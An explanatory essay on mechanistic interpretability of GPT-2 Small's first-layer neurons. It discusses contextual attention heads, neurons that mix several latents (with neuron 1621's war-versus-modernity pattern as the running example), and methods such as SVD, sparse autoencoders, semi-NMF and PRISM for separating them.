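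A broad kernel isn't enough to identify a contextual head either. In GPT-2 Small's sixth layer, three heads with nearly uniform kernels are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict what comes next. The match can be anywhere in the text, so their output depends strongly on content. Later heads can also have less effect when most of their attention goes to the end-of-text marker. The published kernels leave out the first few positions for this reason, but a prediction of a neuron's input would have to include this effect.

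Gibson observes that even in deeper layers, a head's query often depends only on the tokens immediately around the current position, so researchers might still be able to treat the query as fixed while the wider context varies. Gibson also argues that models benefit from keeping the length of any position information stable, because this limits the distortion from LayerNorm. The same benefit should apply to models that don't add position vectors to their embeddings. However, this argument is about what training should favour, and doesn't establish that positions and content separate cleanly in a particular modern model.

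Attention also carries long-range context in models other than GPT-2. The abstract of *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* describes using sparse autoencoders to identify long-range context features in the attention outputs of several model families, with up to 2 billion parameters. These features could come from broad averaging or from heads that pick out a few informative words, so they don't show that those models have an equivalent of the contextual circuit.

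### Gated neurons

Many newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one:

activation = g(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The first factor, the gate, determines how much of the second factor passes through. Even if the surrounding text still reached the neuron as a weighted average, each token would contribute separately to each factor, so researchers would need to rank the tokens twice.

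The two rankings can be hard to combine. Llama's gate function is g(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)), so a gate input of 2 gives about 1.76. Multiplying this by a second input of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, while a second input of −3 gives about −5.3. British text could open the gate in both cases, while the current word or another property of the passage determined the sign. A ranking for the gate alone would correctly suggest "British English" but would not show that the neuron has opposite effects in different British passages.

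Errors multiply too, so if the gate's output and the second input are each 10% too high, the activation is 21% too high. A high correlation for each input would therefore not guarantee an equally good prediction of their product. Methods that run text through the model avoid this calculation, but they need to examine a gated neuron's strongly negative activations as well as its strongly positive ones.

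### Do separately trained models learn the same neurons?

Even a separately trained GPT-2 Small would probably not have a British English neuron at number 704. A neuron's index is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. It is harder to say whether the second model would have an equivalent neuron anywhere.

The 1–5% figure from *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* suggests that most neurons have no close equivalent in a separately trained model. Other models may still detect the same contexts, because the contextual heads supply every first-layer neuron with the same average, and different neurons can divide up the information in it differently. One model might have a single neuron for British English, while another has one for British spelling and one for British place names. Neither of the second model's neurons would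 closely match the first model's, but both models could recognize British English.

The figure also covers neurons of all kinds, so it can't show whether contextual neurons are more or less universal than others. Researchers could test this by comparing token contributions. If two GPT-2 models share a tokenizer, the same 50,257 tokens contribute to each contextual neuron in either model, and researchers could search for pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose contributions are strongly correlated. They would first have to identify the contextual heads in each model, because heads, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily. They should also give common tokens more weight, so that rare tokens, which hardly affect either model's behaviour, don't dominate the comparison.

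## What goes wrong when a neuron mixes several latents?

When a neuron mixes several latents, its highest and lowest token contributions can suggest a single topic while leaving out much of what raises or lowers its input. For example, a neuron's input might rise with signs of war and fall with signs of modern life. Old battles would fill its list of highest contributions, but a peaceful history of a village could also raise its input, and a report on drone strikes might not. Neuron 1621 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small may mix latents in this way.

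### Neuron 1621

One list of the neuron's top contributions includes the years 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943 and 1944, and the name "Sherman". The years all fall within the two world wars. If "Sherman" refers to William Tecumseh Sherman, a general in the American Civil War, then "world wars" is too narrow a label, but the name could also refer to the American tank used in the Second World War. Gibson suspects that the contributions reflect a latent for war minus a latent for the twenty-first century. Tokens from old wars would then rank highest because the first latent gives them a high score and the second subtracts nothing from it.

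The appendix to Gibson's paper gives a different list for the same neuron. It includes "battle", "troops", "Army", "prisoners", "German", "Japanese" and "itzer" (the end of "howitzer"), but none of the years and no "Sherman". DeepSeek R1 copied out these lists, but it probably didn't leave the years out, because this list has all 50 tokens. More likely, the contributions themselves changed between the two calculations. R1 labelled the neuron "Military History" and called it highly coherent.

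The newer list still fits Gibson's suspicion. "Battle" and "troops" could refer to wars of any century, and no token on the list is specific to wars of this century. By contrast, the top tokens for neuron 1733, which R1 labelled "Conflict Reporting", include "militants", "rebels", "humanitarian" and "CNN". The two neurons share eight tokens, among them "troops", "army" and "wounded", so they may both respond to war but in different periods. This is weak evidence, though, since words for modern warfare could simply rank below the top 50 for neuron 1621.

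The bottom list would help, but R1 left it out as generic. Words typical of the twenty-first century might well look generic, because they come from phones, websites, television and politics and share no subject. R1 was also instructed to give one topic per neuron, which made an answer such as "war minus modern life" unlikely.

### How a mixture misleads

We can see the problem by giving four tokens invented scores for war and for modernity, and subtracting one from the other:

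| Token | War score | Modernity score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| parish | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| drone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Instagram | 0 | 5 | −5 |

"1943" would be in the top list and "Instagram" in the bottom one. A reader who saw only the top list would call this a war neuron, and the bottom list would look like everyday modern words.

"Drone" has the same war score as "1943", but its modernity score cancels that out. Its contribution is therefore 0, the same as that of a comma, which has nothing to do with either latent. The ranking puts tokens that are irrelevant to the neuron in the same place as tokens that matter to both latents in opposite ways.

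"Parish" causes the opposite error. It raises the neuron's input because it seldom occurs in modern writing, even though it has no connection to war. Suppose a passage has 50 equally weighted tokens, of which ten are words like "parish" that contribute 2 each and the rest contribute nothing. The passage then adds 10 × 2/50 = 0.4 to the pre-activation. A passage with ten words like "drone" instead adds nothing, though someone relying on the label "war" would predict the reverse.

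A list of the most extreme tokens hides this because it includes only tokens on which the two latents push the neuron's activation in the same direction. A token needs a high war score and a low modernity score to reach the top. Tokens on which the latents push in opposite directions would be the most useful for telling them apart, but they end up in the middle, among thousands of neutral tokens.

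### Why middling tokens matter

The top and bottom 50 tokens together make up about 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and most words in an ordinary passage are on neither list. Each may contribute little, but there are many of them.

Take two passages of 50 equally weighted tokens. Both contain the same two words from a neuron's top list, with contributions of 6 and 5. In the first passage the other 48 tokens contribute nothing, so the average is 11/50 = 0.22. In the second, each of the 48 contributes −0.3, and the average is

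(6 + 5 − 48 × 0.3) / 50 ≈ −0.07

If the bias and the current token together add −0.1, the pre-activation is 0.12 in the first passage and about −0.17 in the second. Both passages contain the same two matches from the top list, so comparing them with the list would give no reason to expect different results. For neuron 1621, the second passage might be a recent web page about a wartime anniversary, in which many ordinary words weakly suggest modern writing.

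More generally, if a share f of the tokens contributes c on average and the rest contribute m, then

average = f · c + (1 − f) · m

With c = 6 and m = −0.3, the average is positive only if f is above 0.3/6.3, or about 4.8%, so at least three of 50 tokens must be strong. Top lists are therefore a better guide to neurons whose strongest tokens are frequent in the relevant texts. An article about planets may use "Jupiter", "telescope" and "NASA" several times in a few sentences, while signs of a text's age are usually weaker and spread over more words.

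One remedy is to rank tokens by how much they affect the neuron over a large body of text:

influence of token t = (frequency of t) × (contribution of t − average contribution)²

where the average gives common tokens more weight. These amounts add up to the variance of the contribution from one token to the next. A word that makes up 1% of all tokens and contributes 0.5 more than average has an influence of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. A word that makes up one token in 100,000 and contributes 8 more than average has an influence of 0.00064. The common word accounts for about four times as much of the variance, though it would never appear in a top list.

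A ranking by influence would undervalue a word like "Hubble" for an astronomy neuron. Topical words cluster, so a word that is very rare overall can appear ten times in one article and have a large effect there. The ranking works best alongside the usual lists, as a way to find common words that those lists leave out.

### Differences, sums and conjunctions

A neuron can combine two latents in several ways:

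- In a *difference*, one latent raises the neuron's input and the other lowers it, as in war minus modernity.
- In a *sum* of unrelated latents, either one raises the input. A neuron might respond to war and also to cooking.
- In a *conjunction*, the input rises only if both latents are present. A neuron might respond to texts that are both about war and old, but to neither property alone.

A polysemantic neuron is usually thought of as a sum of unrelated latents, but a neuron that responds to an odd collection of examples isn't necessarily polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts from superposition, which is one possible explanation. The neuron may instead respond to a single property that the observer doesn't recognise. A commenter on the post gives the example of entropy. Many processes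 increase entropy, including the mixing of two gases, so someone who had never heard of it might conclude that a neuron tracking it was polysemantic.

Some labels in Gibson's appendix raise the possibility that a neuron mixes several latents. R1 labeled neuron 1768 "Programming and Game Mechanics" and described its topic as a hybrid. The neuron's top tokens include "var", "config" and "array", and also "spawn", "chest", "mana" and "Nether". These could come from two unrelated latents, but they would also all fit a single kind of text, instructions for modifying computer games. "Nether" is a region in *Minecraft*, a game that players often modify.

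R1 described neuron 1797 as a blend of legal and historical language, but the neuron may represent only one latent, old-fashioned English. That would explain nearly all of its tokens, which include "shall", "unto", "thy", "thou", "morrow" and "persons". The legal ones fit too, because legal writing preserves old expressions.

Neuron 1408 is harder to classify because its list mixes football terms with signs of British English. "Goals", "penalty" and "squad" could belong to one latent, and "favour", "centre" and "recogn" to another. In the contextual circuit, "favour" makes the same contribution in a cookery column as in a match report. But if the neuron is still inactive on cookery columns, its activations will look like those of a neuron for British football.

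The bias makes this possible. Return to the invented neuron, and suppose that a passage about war adds 3 to its pre-activation and a modern passage subtracts 2. The surrounding text then contributes 3 for an old war, 1 for a modern war, 0 for an old text about peacetime and −2 for a modern one. The bias and the current token set the starting level, to which these amounts are added:

| Starting level | Old war | Modern war | Old peace | Modern peace | Positive for |
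|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | Old war only |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | War of any period |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Everything except modern peace |

The token contributions are the same in every row, so the top and bottom lists would be identical. But with a starting level of −2, GELU turns the four pre-activations into about 0.84, −0.16, −0.05 and 0. The neuron is clearly active only if the passage is both old and about war, so a difference behaves like a conjunction. A sum of two positive latents can also behave like a conjunction if its starting level is too low for either latent to activate the neuron alone.

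The current token contributes to the starting level, so the same neuron can follow different rules at different words. At "the", the starting level might be −2, and the neuron would respond only to old wars. At "soldiers", it might be −0.5, and the neuron would respond to any war. A label for a mixed neuron may therefore be accurate at some words and wrong at others.

A first-layer neuron can also receive a conjunction directly, such as war and age, but only through individual words. The contextual circuit averages the words' separate contributions, so it can't multiply evidence of war by evidence of age. But some words, such as "musket" and "Luftwaffe", indicate both. If these had large contributions while "battle" and "parish" had none, the neuron's input would rise only in texts about old wars. Neuron 1621 doesn't fit this description well, because its top list includes "battle", "enemy"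 and "combat", which could refer to a war in any period.

In deeper layers, conjunctions no longer depend on such words. A first-layer neuron that is active only on old wars passes its output to later layers, where another neuron can use it as a single input. Mixtures that are separable in the first layer may therefore be harder to recognise in later layers.

### Crossing war with period

We can find out how a neuron combines two latents by testing it on texts with every combination of them. For neuron 1621, these are old and modern texts about war, and old and modern texts about peacetime life. We should measure how much the surrounding text adds to the neuron's input before the bias and GELU.

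Here are the average contributions that three invented neurons might receive:

| Type of neuron | Old war | Modern war | Old peace | Modern peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War minus modernity | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| War plus cooking | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| War and old together | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single number, called the interaction, measures whether the effect of a text's age depends on its subject:

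interaction = (old war − modern war) − (old peace − modern peace)

For war minus modernity, this is (3 − 1) − (0 + 2) = 0, because a modern text loses 2 whatever its subject. For war plus cooking, it is also 0, but because age has no effect. For the conjunction, it is (3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 3.

If we measured only final activations, we could easily mistake the difference for the conjunction. With a starting level of −2, the conjunction's pre-activations are 1, −2, −2 and −2, which GELU turns into about 0.84, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. The corresponding activations for war minus modernity are 0.84, −0.16, −0.05 and 0, so both neurons appear to respond only to old wars.

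Researchers could collect 100 passages for each of the four combinations and measure the six heads' contribution to the neuron with " the" at position 512, as in Gibson's accuracy checks. They would then average these contributions for each combination and calculate the interaction.

If the contributions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the interaction. That is precise enough to distinguish an interaction of 0 from an interaction of 3, and probably to detect a much weaker conjunction.

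Choosing the passages takes more care than the arithmetic. If the old war texts were soldiers' letters and the modern ones were news reports, the test could not separate the effect of age from that of genre. It would be better to use newspaper articles from 1943 and 2015, half about fighting and half about local affairs. The modern texts should date from before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, so that the model could have learned their vocabulary.

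"Twenty-first century" could also refer to either when a text was written or the period it describes. A history of the Second World War published in 2015 can distinguish the two. If it raises the neuron's input as much as a newspaper from 1943 does, the neuron is probably sensitive to the period described. If it raises the input less, modern prose itself may lower the input.

Even a well-designed test can reveal only the latents that its texts contain. A neuron that responds to both war and cooking would look like a pure war neuron in the table, because none of the four groups of texts includes recipes. Researchers still need a way to guess which latents to cross.

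Year tokens offer a quick check that doesn't require any passages. GPT-2 has single tokens for many years, and each has a contribution to neuron 1621. If the neuron responded only to war, the contributions should peak around 1914–1918 and 1939–1945 and stay roughly level elsewhere. A modernity latent with a negative effect would add a decline towards the present, so 1925 would have a higher contribution than 2015 even though neither year is best known for a war. The five years in the top list are all war years, so only the years outside the list could distinguish the two explanations.

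### The interpretability illusion

Mixtures also mislead researchers who run text through a model and read the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neurons in BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something much more complicated. They found the same effect in weighted sums of several neurons' activations, so studying combinations instead of single neurons doesn't remove the problem.

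Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of common corpora, each of which contains only a small part of all possible English sentences. The invented neuron for war minus modernity shows how this could happen. An archive of Victorian village records might contain almost nothing about war, so the top passages would describe parish life and the neuron would look like one for the church or the countryside. In a collection of military memoirs, it would look like a war neuron. Each label would be accurate for its corpus, but neither would include the modernity latent.

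This can happen even when the corpus includes some text on the missing topic. If 95% of the sentences that strongly activate a neuron are about one topic, ten sentences drawn at random from them will all be about that topic roughly 60% of the time. A list of ten would therefore often include no examples of a second latent that accounted for the other 5%, even though that latent could be the main one in another corpus.

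The other cause they identify is the geometry of BERT's embedding space, or how sentence vectors are arranged in it. If sentences from two corpora lie in different regions, the sentences furthest along any direction will come from a different group in each corpus. Neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so each group may look like a concept even if the direction has no simple meaning.

A neuron that shows different patterns in different corpora may still have only one latent, which researchers have labeled too narrowly in each corpus. For example, they might label the neuron "battles", "regiments" and "wartime letters" in three corpora when a single latent for war would fit all three. To tell whether the neuron mixes several latents, a researcher would have to test the labels found in one corpus on text from the others.

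The problem also arises outside language models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined methods for explaining image-recognition networks. These methods run a trained network on a new set of images with labelled concepts and look for correlations between the labels and the network's outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues say researchers commonly overlook three factors, one of which is the choice of that dataset.

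### Does reading the weights avoid the illusion?

Gibson argues that the weight-based method is less vulnerable to interpretability illusions because its findings are properties of the model, not of a dataset. The argument holds for one of the two causes Bolukbasi and colleagues identified, the narrowness of common corpora. The method calculates a contribution for every token in the vocabulary, so the topics that can appear in the results don't depend on a choice of texts.

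Searching varied text helps most when a neuron sums unrelated latents. If words about war and words about cooking contribute equally to a neuron, its top-activating passages will include both topics. A search through only military memoirs would find the war passages but miss the recipes.

But one latent can still keep another out of the list of top tokens. Suppose 60 war tokens each contribute 6 to a neuron and 200 cooking tokens each contribute 5. War tokens take all 50 places in the list, even though cooking matters about as much to the neuron. A passage in which eight of 50 equally weighted tokens are war tokens adds 0.96 to the pre-activation, and a passage with ten cooking tokens adds 1.0.

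The method has little advantage for differences, because the top of a ranking shows only tokens on which the latents agree, whether or not the ranking came from a corpus. Gibson's cut-offs also apply only to the largest contributions, so those contributions determine which neurons researchers examine. If two latents largely cancel on their strongest words, the neuron may fall below the cut-off even though it responds to thousands of weaker words.

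A corpus gives a more realistic picture than a ranking of the vocabulary in one respect. Its strongest activations come from passages that someone wrote, where common and rare words appear in natural proportions, which the ranking ignores.

The method also depends partly on data, because the calibration text sets the softmax denominators. Suppose one token contributes 4 through one head and 2 through another, for a total of 6, while a second token contributes 1 and 4.5, for a total of 5.5. If the first head's denominator were 25% higher, the totals would be 5.2 and 5.3, and the second token would rank higher. A different calibration text could therefore change which tokens reach the top 50, although it is unlikely to replace one topic with another. This is one possible reason the years disappeared from the list for neuron 1621, but Gibson does not explain the change.

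The main strength of the weight-based method is that it produces the whole ranking. After a corpus search, a researcher who suspects a second latent may have to find new texts and run the model again. With the weights, all 50,257 contributions are already available, including those of "drone", "parish" and every year token. Sampling tokens from the middle of the ranking, or comparing groups of words chosen in advance, would take almost no extra work. Gibson's published lists don't include the full ranking, so readers can't use them to check whether neuron 1621 subtracts modernity from war.

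## Can a mixed neuron be separated into its latents?

Gibson has suggested using singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of numbers into simpler components, to separate a neuron's token contributions into latents. Ideally, this would split neuron 1621's contributions into one set for war and another for modernity. However, a single neuron's contributions don't contain enough information for this. Any method also needs other neurons or a collection of texts, and an assumption about what latents are like. Gibson offers SVD only as an idea and gives no results for any neuron.

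### Why one neuron isn't enough

Here are two ways to split the contributions of the invented neuron for war minus modernity:

| Token | Contribution | War minus modernity | The past minus social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 6 | 4 − (−2) | 6 − 0 |
| parish | 2 | 0 − (−2) | 2 − 0 |
| drone | 0 | 4 − 4 | 0 − 0 |
| Instagram | −5 | 0 − 5 | 0 − 5 |

Both fit perfectly, and so would infinitely many other splits. If a is the neuron's list of contributions and v is any other list of the same length, then a = v + (a − v). SVD doesn't help, because the only component of a table with one row is the row itself, rescaled.

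A second neuron can rule out some of the splits. Suppose it adds war and modernity, so its contributions are 2, −2, 8 and 5. War and modernity then explain both neurons, but "the past" and "social media" don't, because both give "drone" a score of 0 and no combination of them can produce its 8.

Even hundreds of neurons don't determine the latents uniquely. If every neuron mixes war and modernity in some proportion, we could replace the two latents with their sum and their difference, adjust the proportions, and fit every neuron equally well. The same is true if we use activations on many texts instead of contributions from many tokens. We can use the extra data to find how many independent latents the neurons share, but we need a further assumption to choose between the possible versions of those latents.

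### What SVD assumes

SVD would start from the full table of contributions, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. It finds the list of token scores that accounts for as much of the table as possible when the list is scaled separately for each neuron. It then does the same for what is left, and so on. Each list must be orthogonal to the others, so multiplying any two entry by entry and summing the products gives zero.

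Related topics break this rule because they share vocabulary. Suppose one neuron responds only to astronomy and another only to physics, and "gravity" counts as evidence for both:

| | telescope | gravity | electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy neuron | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Physics neuron | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First SVD component | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second SVD component | 2 | 0 | −2 |

SVD represents the two monosemantic neurons as mixtures of two components, "science" and "astronomy minus physics". The astronomy neuron is the sum of these components, and the physics neuron is the first minus the second. SVD could likewise return a component in GPT-2 that looks like war minus modernity even if the model had separate neurons for war and modernity.

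SVD also gives at most 768 components, because each contribution in the table is a dot product of two vectors with 768 entries, one for the token and one for the neuron. If the layer represents more latents than that through superposition, some of them can't have their own component. A plain SVD also gives rare tokens, such as glitch tokens, the same importance as "the". Weighting the tokens by frequency would reduce this problem.

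*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) compares the constraints behind several similar methods, which describe each example as a combination of concepts. The last column applies them to a text about a modern war:

| Method | Constraint | Effect on war and modernity |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of SVD | Concepts are orthogonal | Blends them if they overlap |
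| K-means clustering | Each example has exactly one concept | The text is about war or modern, but not both |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | Modernity can't lower a neuron's activation |
| Semi-NMF | A concept can't be present to a negative degree, but its effects can be negative | Modernity can lower a neuron's activation |

Semi-NMF suits a difference like the one suspected in neuron 1621 because a text can't be less than zero per cent modern, but being modern can still have a negative weight.

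### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few latents are present at any one time. To train one on the neurons of a layer, a researcher would:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations of all the layer's neurons at each position as a vector, x.
2. Turn x into a longer list of feature values, f = g(W(x − b) + c), where g replaces negative numbers with zero.
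3. Rebuild x as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each feature has its own vector d of length 1.
4. Adjust W, b, c and the vectors d to make |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible.

The first term in step 4 penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. After training, the entry for neuron 1621 in each feature's vector d shows how much that feature raises or lowers the neuron's activation.

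The second term also determines whether training finds features for war and modernity or for their sum and difference. Suppose the vectors for war and modernity are orthogonal, and a text contains war with a strength of 1 and no modernity. With a feature for war, the feature strengths add up to 1. With features for the sum and the difference, each has a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, so training favours the war feature.

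This works less well for a latent that is present most of the time. Most text on the web is modern, so a modernity feature would be active almost everywhere and would incur the penalty each time. A feature for old text would incur it less often. Lowering a neuron's activation on modern text has the same effect as raising it on old text and changing the constant b, so a sparse autoencoder might describe neuron 1621 as "war plus old", which would be just as accurate as "war minus modernity".

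In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found features for contexts such as DNA sequences and Base64, and "token-in-context" features, such as one for "the" in mathematical writing. That model's MLP comes directly after the first attention heads, as do the first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small. Token-in-context features are relevant to mixed neurons because a neuron's response to the surrounding text can change with the current word.

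A sparse autoencoder trained on activations might still miss a difference in neuron 1621, because GELU can make a difference look like a conjunction. Decomposing the output of the attention heads, before the neuron applies GELU, may be better. The dot product of each feature's vector in the residual stream with the neuron's input weights would then show how much the feature raises or lowers the pre-activation.

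*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that head 9 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one of Gibson's six contextual heads, has a family of features that track long-range context, including headlines and sequential lists. It also identifies head 5 as a duplicate-token head, based on nine of the ten features examined, which agrees with Gibson's account. These features describe what the heads write, so the dot products would still be needed to learn how neuron 1621 responds to that output.

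Researchers have since become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues describe the family of methods that includes them as dominant, but say that supervised methods, which use labelled examples, often outperform it. They also note that the rebuilt activations differ from the originals by an error that no feature explains. A larger autoencoder can split a feature into narrower ones, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, leaving the general feature inactive where it should apply. The number of latents a researcher finds in a neuron can therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

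In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) add that sparse autoencoders often do poorly in causal tests, which change a feature and measure the effect on the model's output. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two autoencoders split neuron 1621 in different ways, we would need other evidence to tell which split, if either, reflects how the model works.

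### Splitting a layer into groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues use semi-NMF instead. They record the activations of a layer's neurons on n tokens in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Y contains no negative numbers and shows how strongly each group is present at each token. The activation of neuron j at token i is therefore approximately

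Z[j,1] · Y[1,i] + … + Z[j,k] · Y[k,i]

A mixed neuron's row in Z shows which groups it belongs to, with entries that can be positive or negative. For example, neuron 1621 might have an entry of 0.8 in a war group and −0.5 in a group for modern life. Y shows which tokens each group came from, so researchers can label the groups by reading the passages containing those tokens.

The algorithm starts from random numbers and improves Z and Y in turn. At each step it keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. In GPT-2 Small it keeps the top 5%, so each group has about 154 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. With 100 groups, a neuron belongs to five on average. Setting the smaller entries to zero may remove a latent from a neuron's row if the latent has a weak effect on that neuron.

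Shafran and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini then described each group from the passages where it was strongest, and wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the group's average match to the fitting sentences to its average match to the others. More than 75% of the groups scored above zero, a result comparable to or better than that of large public sparse autoencoders.

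Scores were especially high in the first layers of GPT-2 and Llama. In Llama, they averaged 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that early activations are easier to separate because they have passed through fewer attention layers and so mix fewer concepts.

This sounds encouraging for neuron 1621, but the test has two drawbacks for contextual neurons. First, it uses only the best-matching token in each sentence, so a group that detects one word, such as the one for "resonate" among the published Llama examples, can score as well as one that follows a topic. Second, the texts are single sentences, few of which would give a contextual neuron much to respond to.

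The researchers also tested whether the groups affect what a model writes. They had Llama and Gemma continue the phrase "I think that" while they amplified one group at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and how well they expressed the concept. The groups did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples. But the combined scores were low. On a scale from 0 to 2, the averages for Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best one.

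The comparison also put some sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because they were trained on the same 200 sentences, which made their training unstable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls semi-NMF competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations but notes that large comparisons remain scarce. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups in their benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the method would work with thousands.

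The clearest evidence that neurons have several roles comes from the days of the week. The groups for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each day has some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core neurons raised the next-word scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Wednesday raised the score for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the scores for the other days by 2.7 to 4.3.

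A core neuron that is active on every day of the week could look polysemantic to someone who studied only that neuron, though it represents something simple. Neurons for war might also share a core, with other neurons added for particular periods. Shafran and colleagues did not test this and report no results for neuron 1621. Its layer was among those they could decompose, so a natural next step would be to repeat the analysis with long passages on war and peace from different periods.

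### Giving one neuron several descriptions

Another approach keeps the neuron whole and sorts the texts that activate it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method with three steps:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from web pages through the model and sample 1,000 from the top 1% by the neuron's average activation.
2. Use another model to turn each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters with K-means.
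3. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster and ask for a short description of what they share.

Ranking excerpts by average activation suits contextual neurons, which tend to be active through much of a passage. Sampling from the whole top 1% also makes it less likely that excerpts for one latent will fill the sample and leave out another's. In GPT-2 XL, for example, OpenAI's earlier project had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles.

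To test a description, the researchers generated text to match it and measured how often this text activated the neuron more than control text did. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for GPT-2 XL neurons:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

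OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64, about the same as PRISM's average. PRISM's 0.85 is the score of the best of five descriptions, and choosing the best of five raises the score of even random descriptions from 0.52 to 0.65. The best PRISM description still scores well above the best of five random ones.

The scores were lower for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the best of five averaged 0.71. They were lower still for sparse autoencoder features, at 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma. The researchers take this as further reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders make models easier to interpret, although the neurons and the features came from different models.

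PRISM also measures how polysemantic a neuron is by comparing its five descriptions. If the descriptions are similar in meaning, PRISM treats the neuron as close to monosemantic. This measure matched human judgement well, but the check covered only six cases, all rated by one of the researchers.

The measure could be misleading for a neuron that responds to dialect or style. The excerpts that activate a British English neuron might be about football, politics, cooking, property and television. Clustering them by meaning would produce five very different descriptions, one for each topic, so the neuron would look highly polysemantic even if it responded only to dialect. To recognise the mistake, someone would have to notice that all five clusters use British spelling.

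PRISM works best for a neuron that sums unrelated latents, such as war and cooking, because each latent would probably form its own cluster. It works less well for a difference because it uses only positive activations. For war minus modernity, the five clusters might contain battles, prisoners, naval history, regiments and village life. None would contain the modern texts that lower the neuron's input, so the descriptions would not mention modernity.

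The published tests couldn't have included neuron 1621, because they used sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 Small and covered MLP neurons only in GPT-2 XL and Llama. But applying PRISM to the neuron would be straightforward, and adding a second set of clusters for the texts with the lowest pre-activations could reveal the subtracted side of a difference.

### Working with neurons as they are

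Separating neurons into latents may not always be necessary. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as parts of a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They mainly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B predicts a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used 300 sentence pairs to find the important units and 40 to test them.

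For each circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other units with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference of the full model − preference with no units)

"No units" means every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit's activations, to check that the preference disappeared.

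About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each position where it mattered. Sparse autoencoder features needed circuits of a similar size. Earlier work found neurons much less efficient, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. Many studies measured the MLP's output after it had combined its neurons, which required circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's importance. The main result also held for two Gemma models.

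A small circuit doesn't imply that its neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could help with verb agreement and also respond to war, and this test would detect only the first role. The result does weaken one argument for replacing neurons with learned features, that each behaviour is spread over too many neurons. Arora and colleagues recommend that researchers learn all they can from neurons first.

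They also describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This makes sense for Llama, whose gated neurons can have large activations of either sign. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive activations are less clear but seem to include plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A single description would have to cover both patterns or omit one.

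Even a neuron's positive and negative descriptions together can miss its role in a circuit. Neuron 725 in the same layer is part of the circuit for verb agreement, but its positive description is about chemical production, and its negative one lists French verb forms, beginning with "pourrait", "pourra", "va" and "a". Neither mentions agreement, but those four forms are all third-person singular, so the neuron may track grammatical number as well as language.

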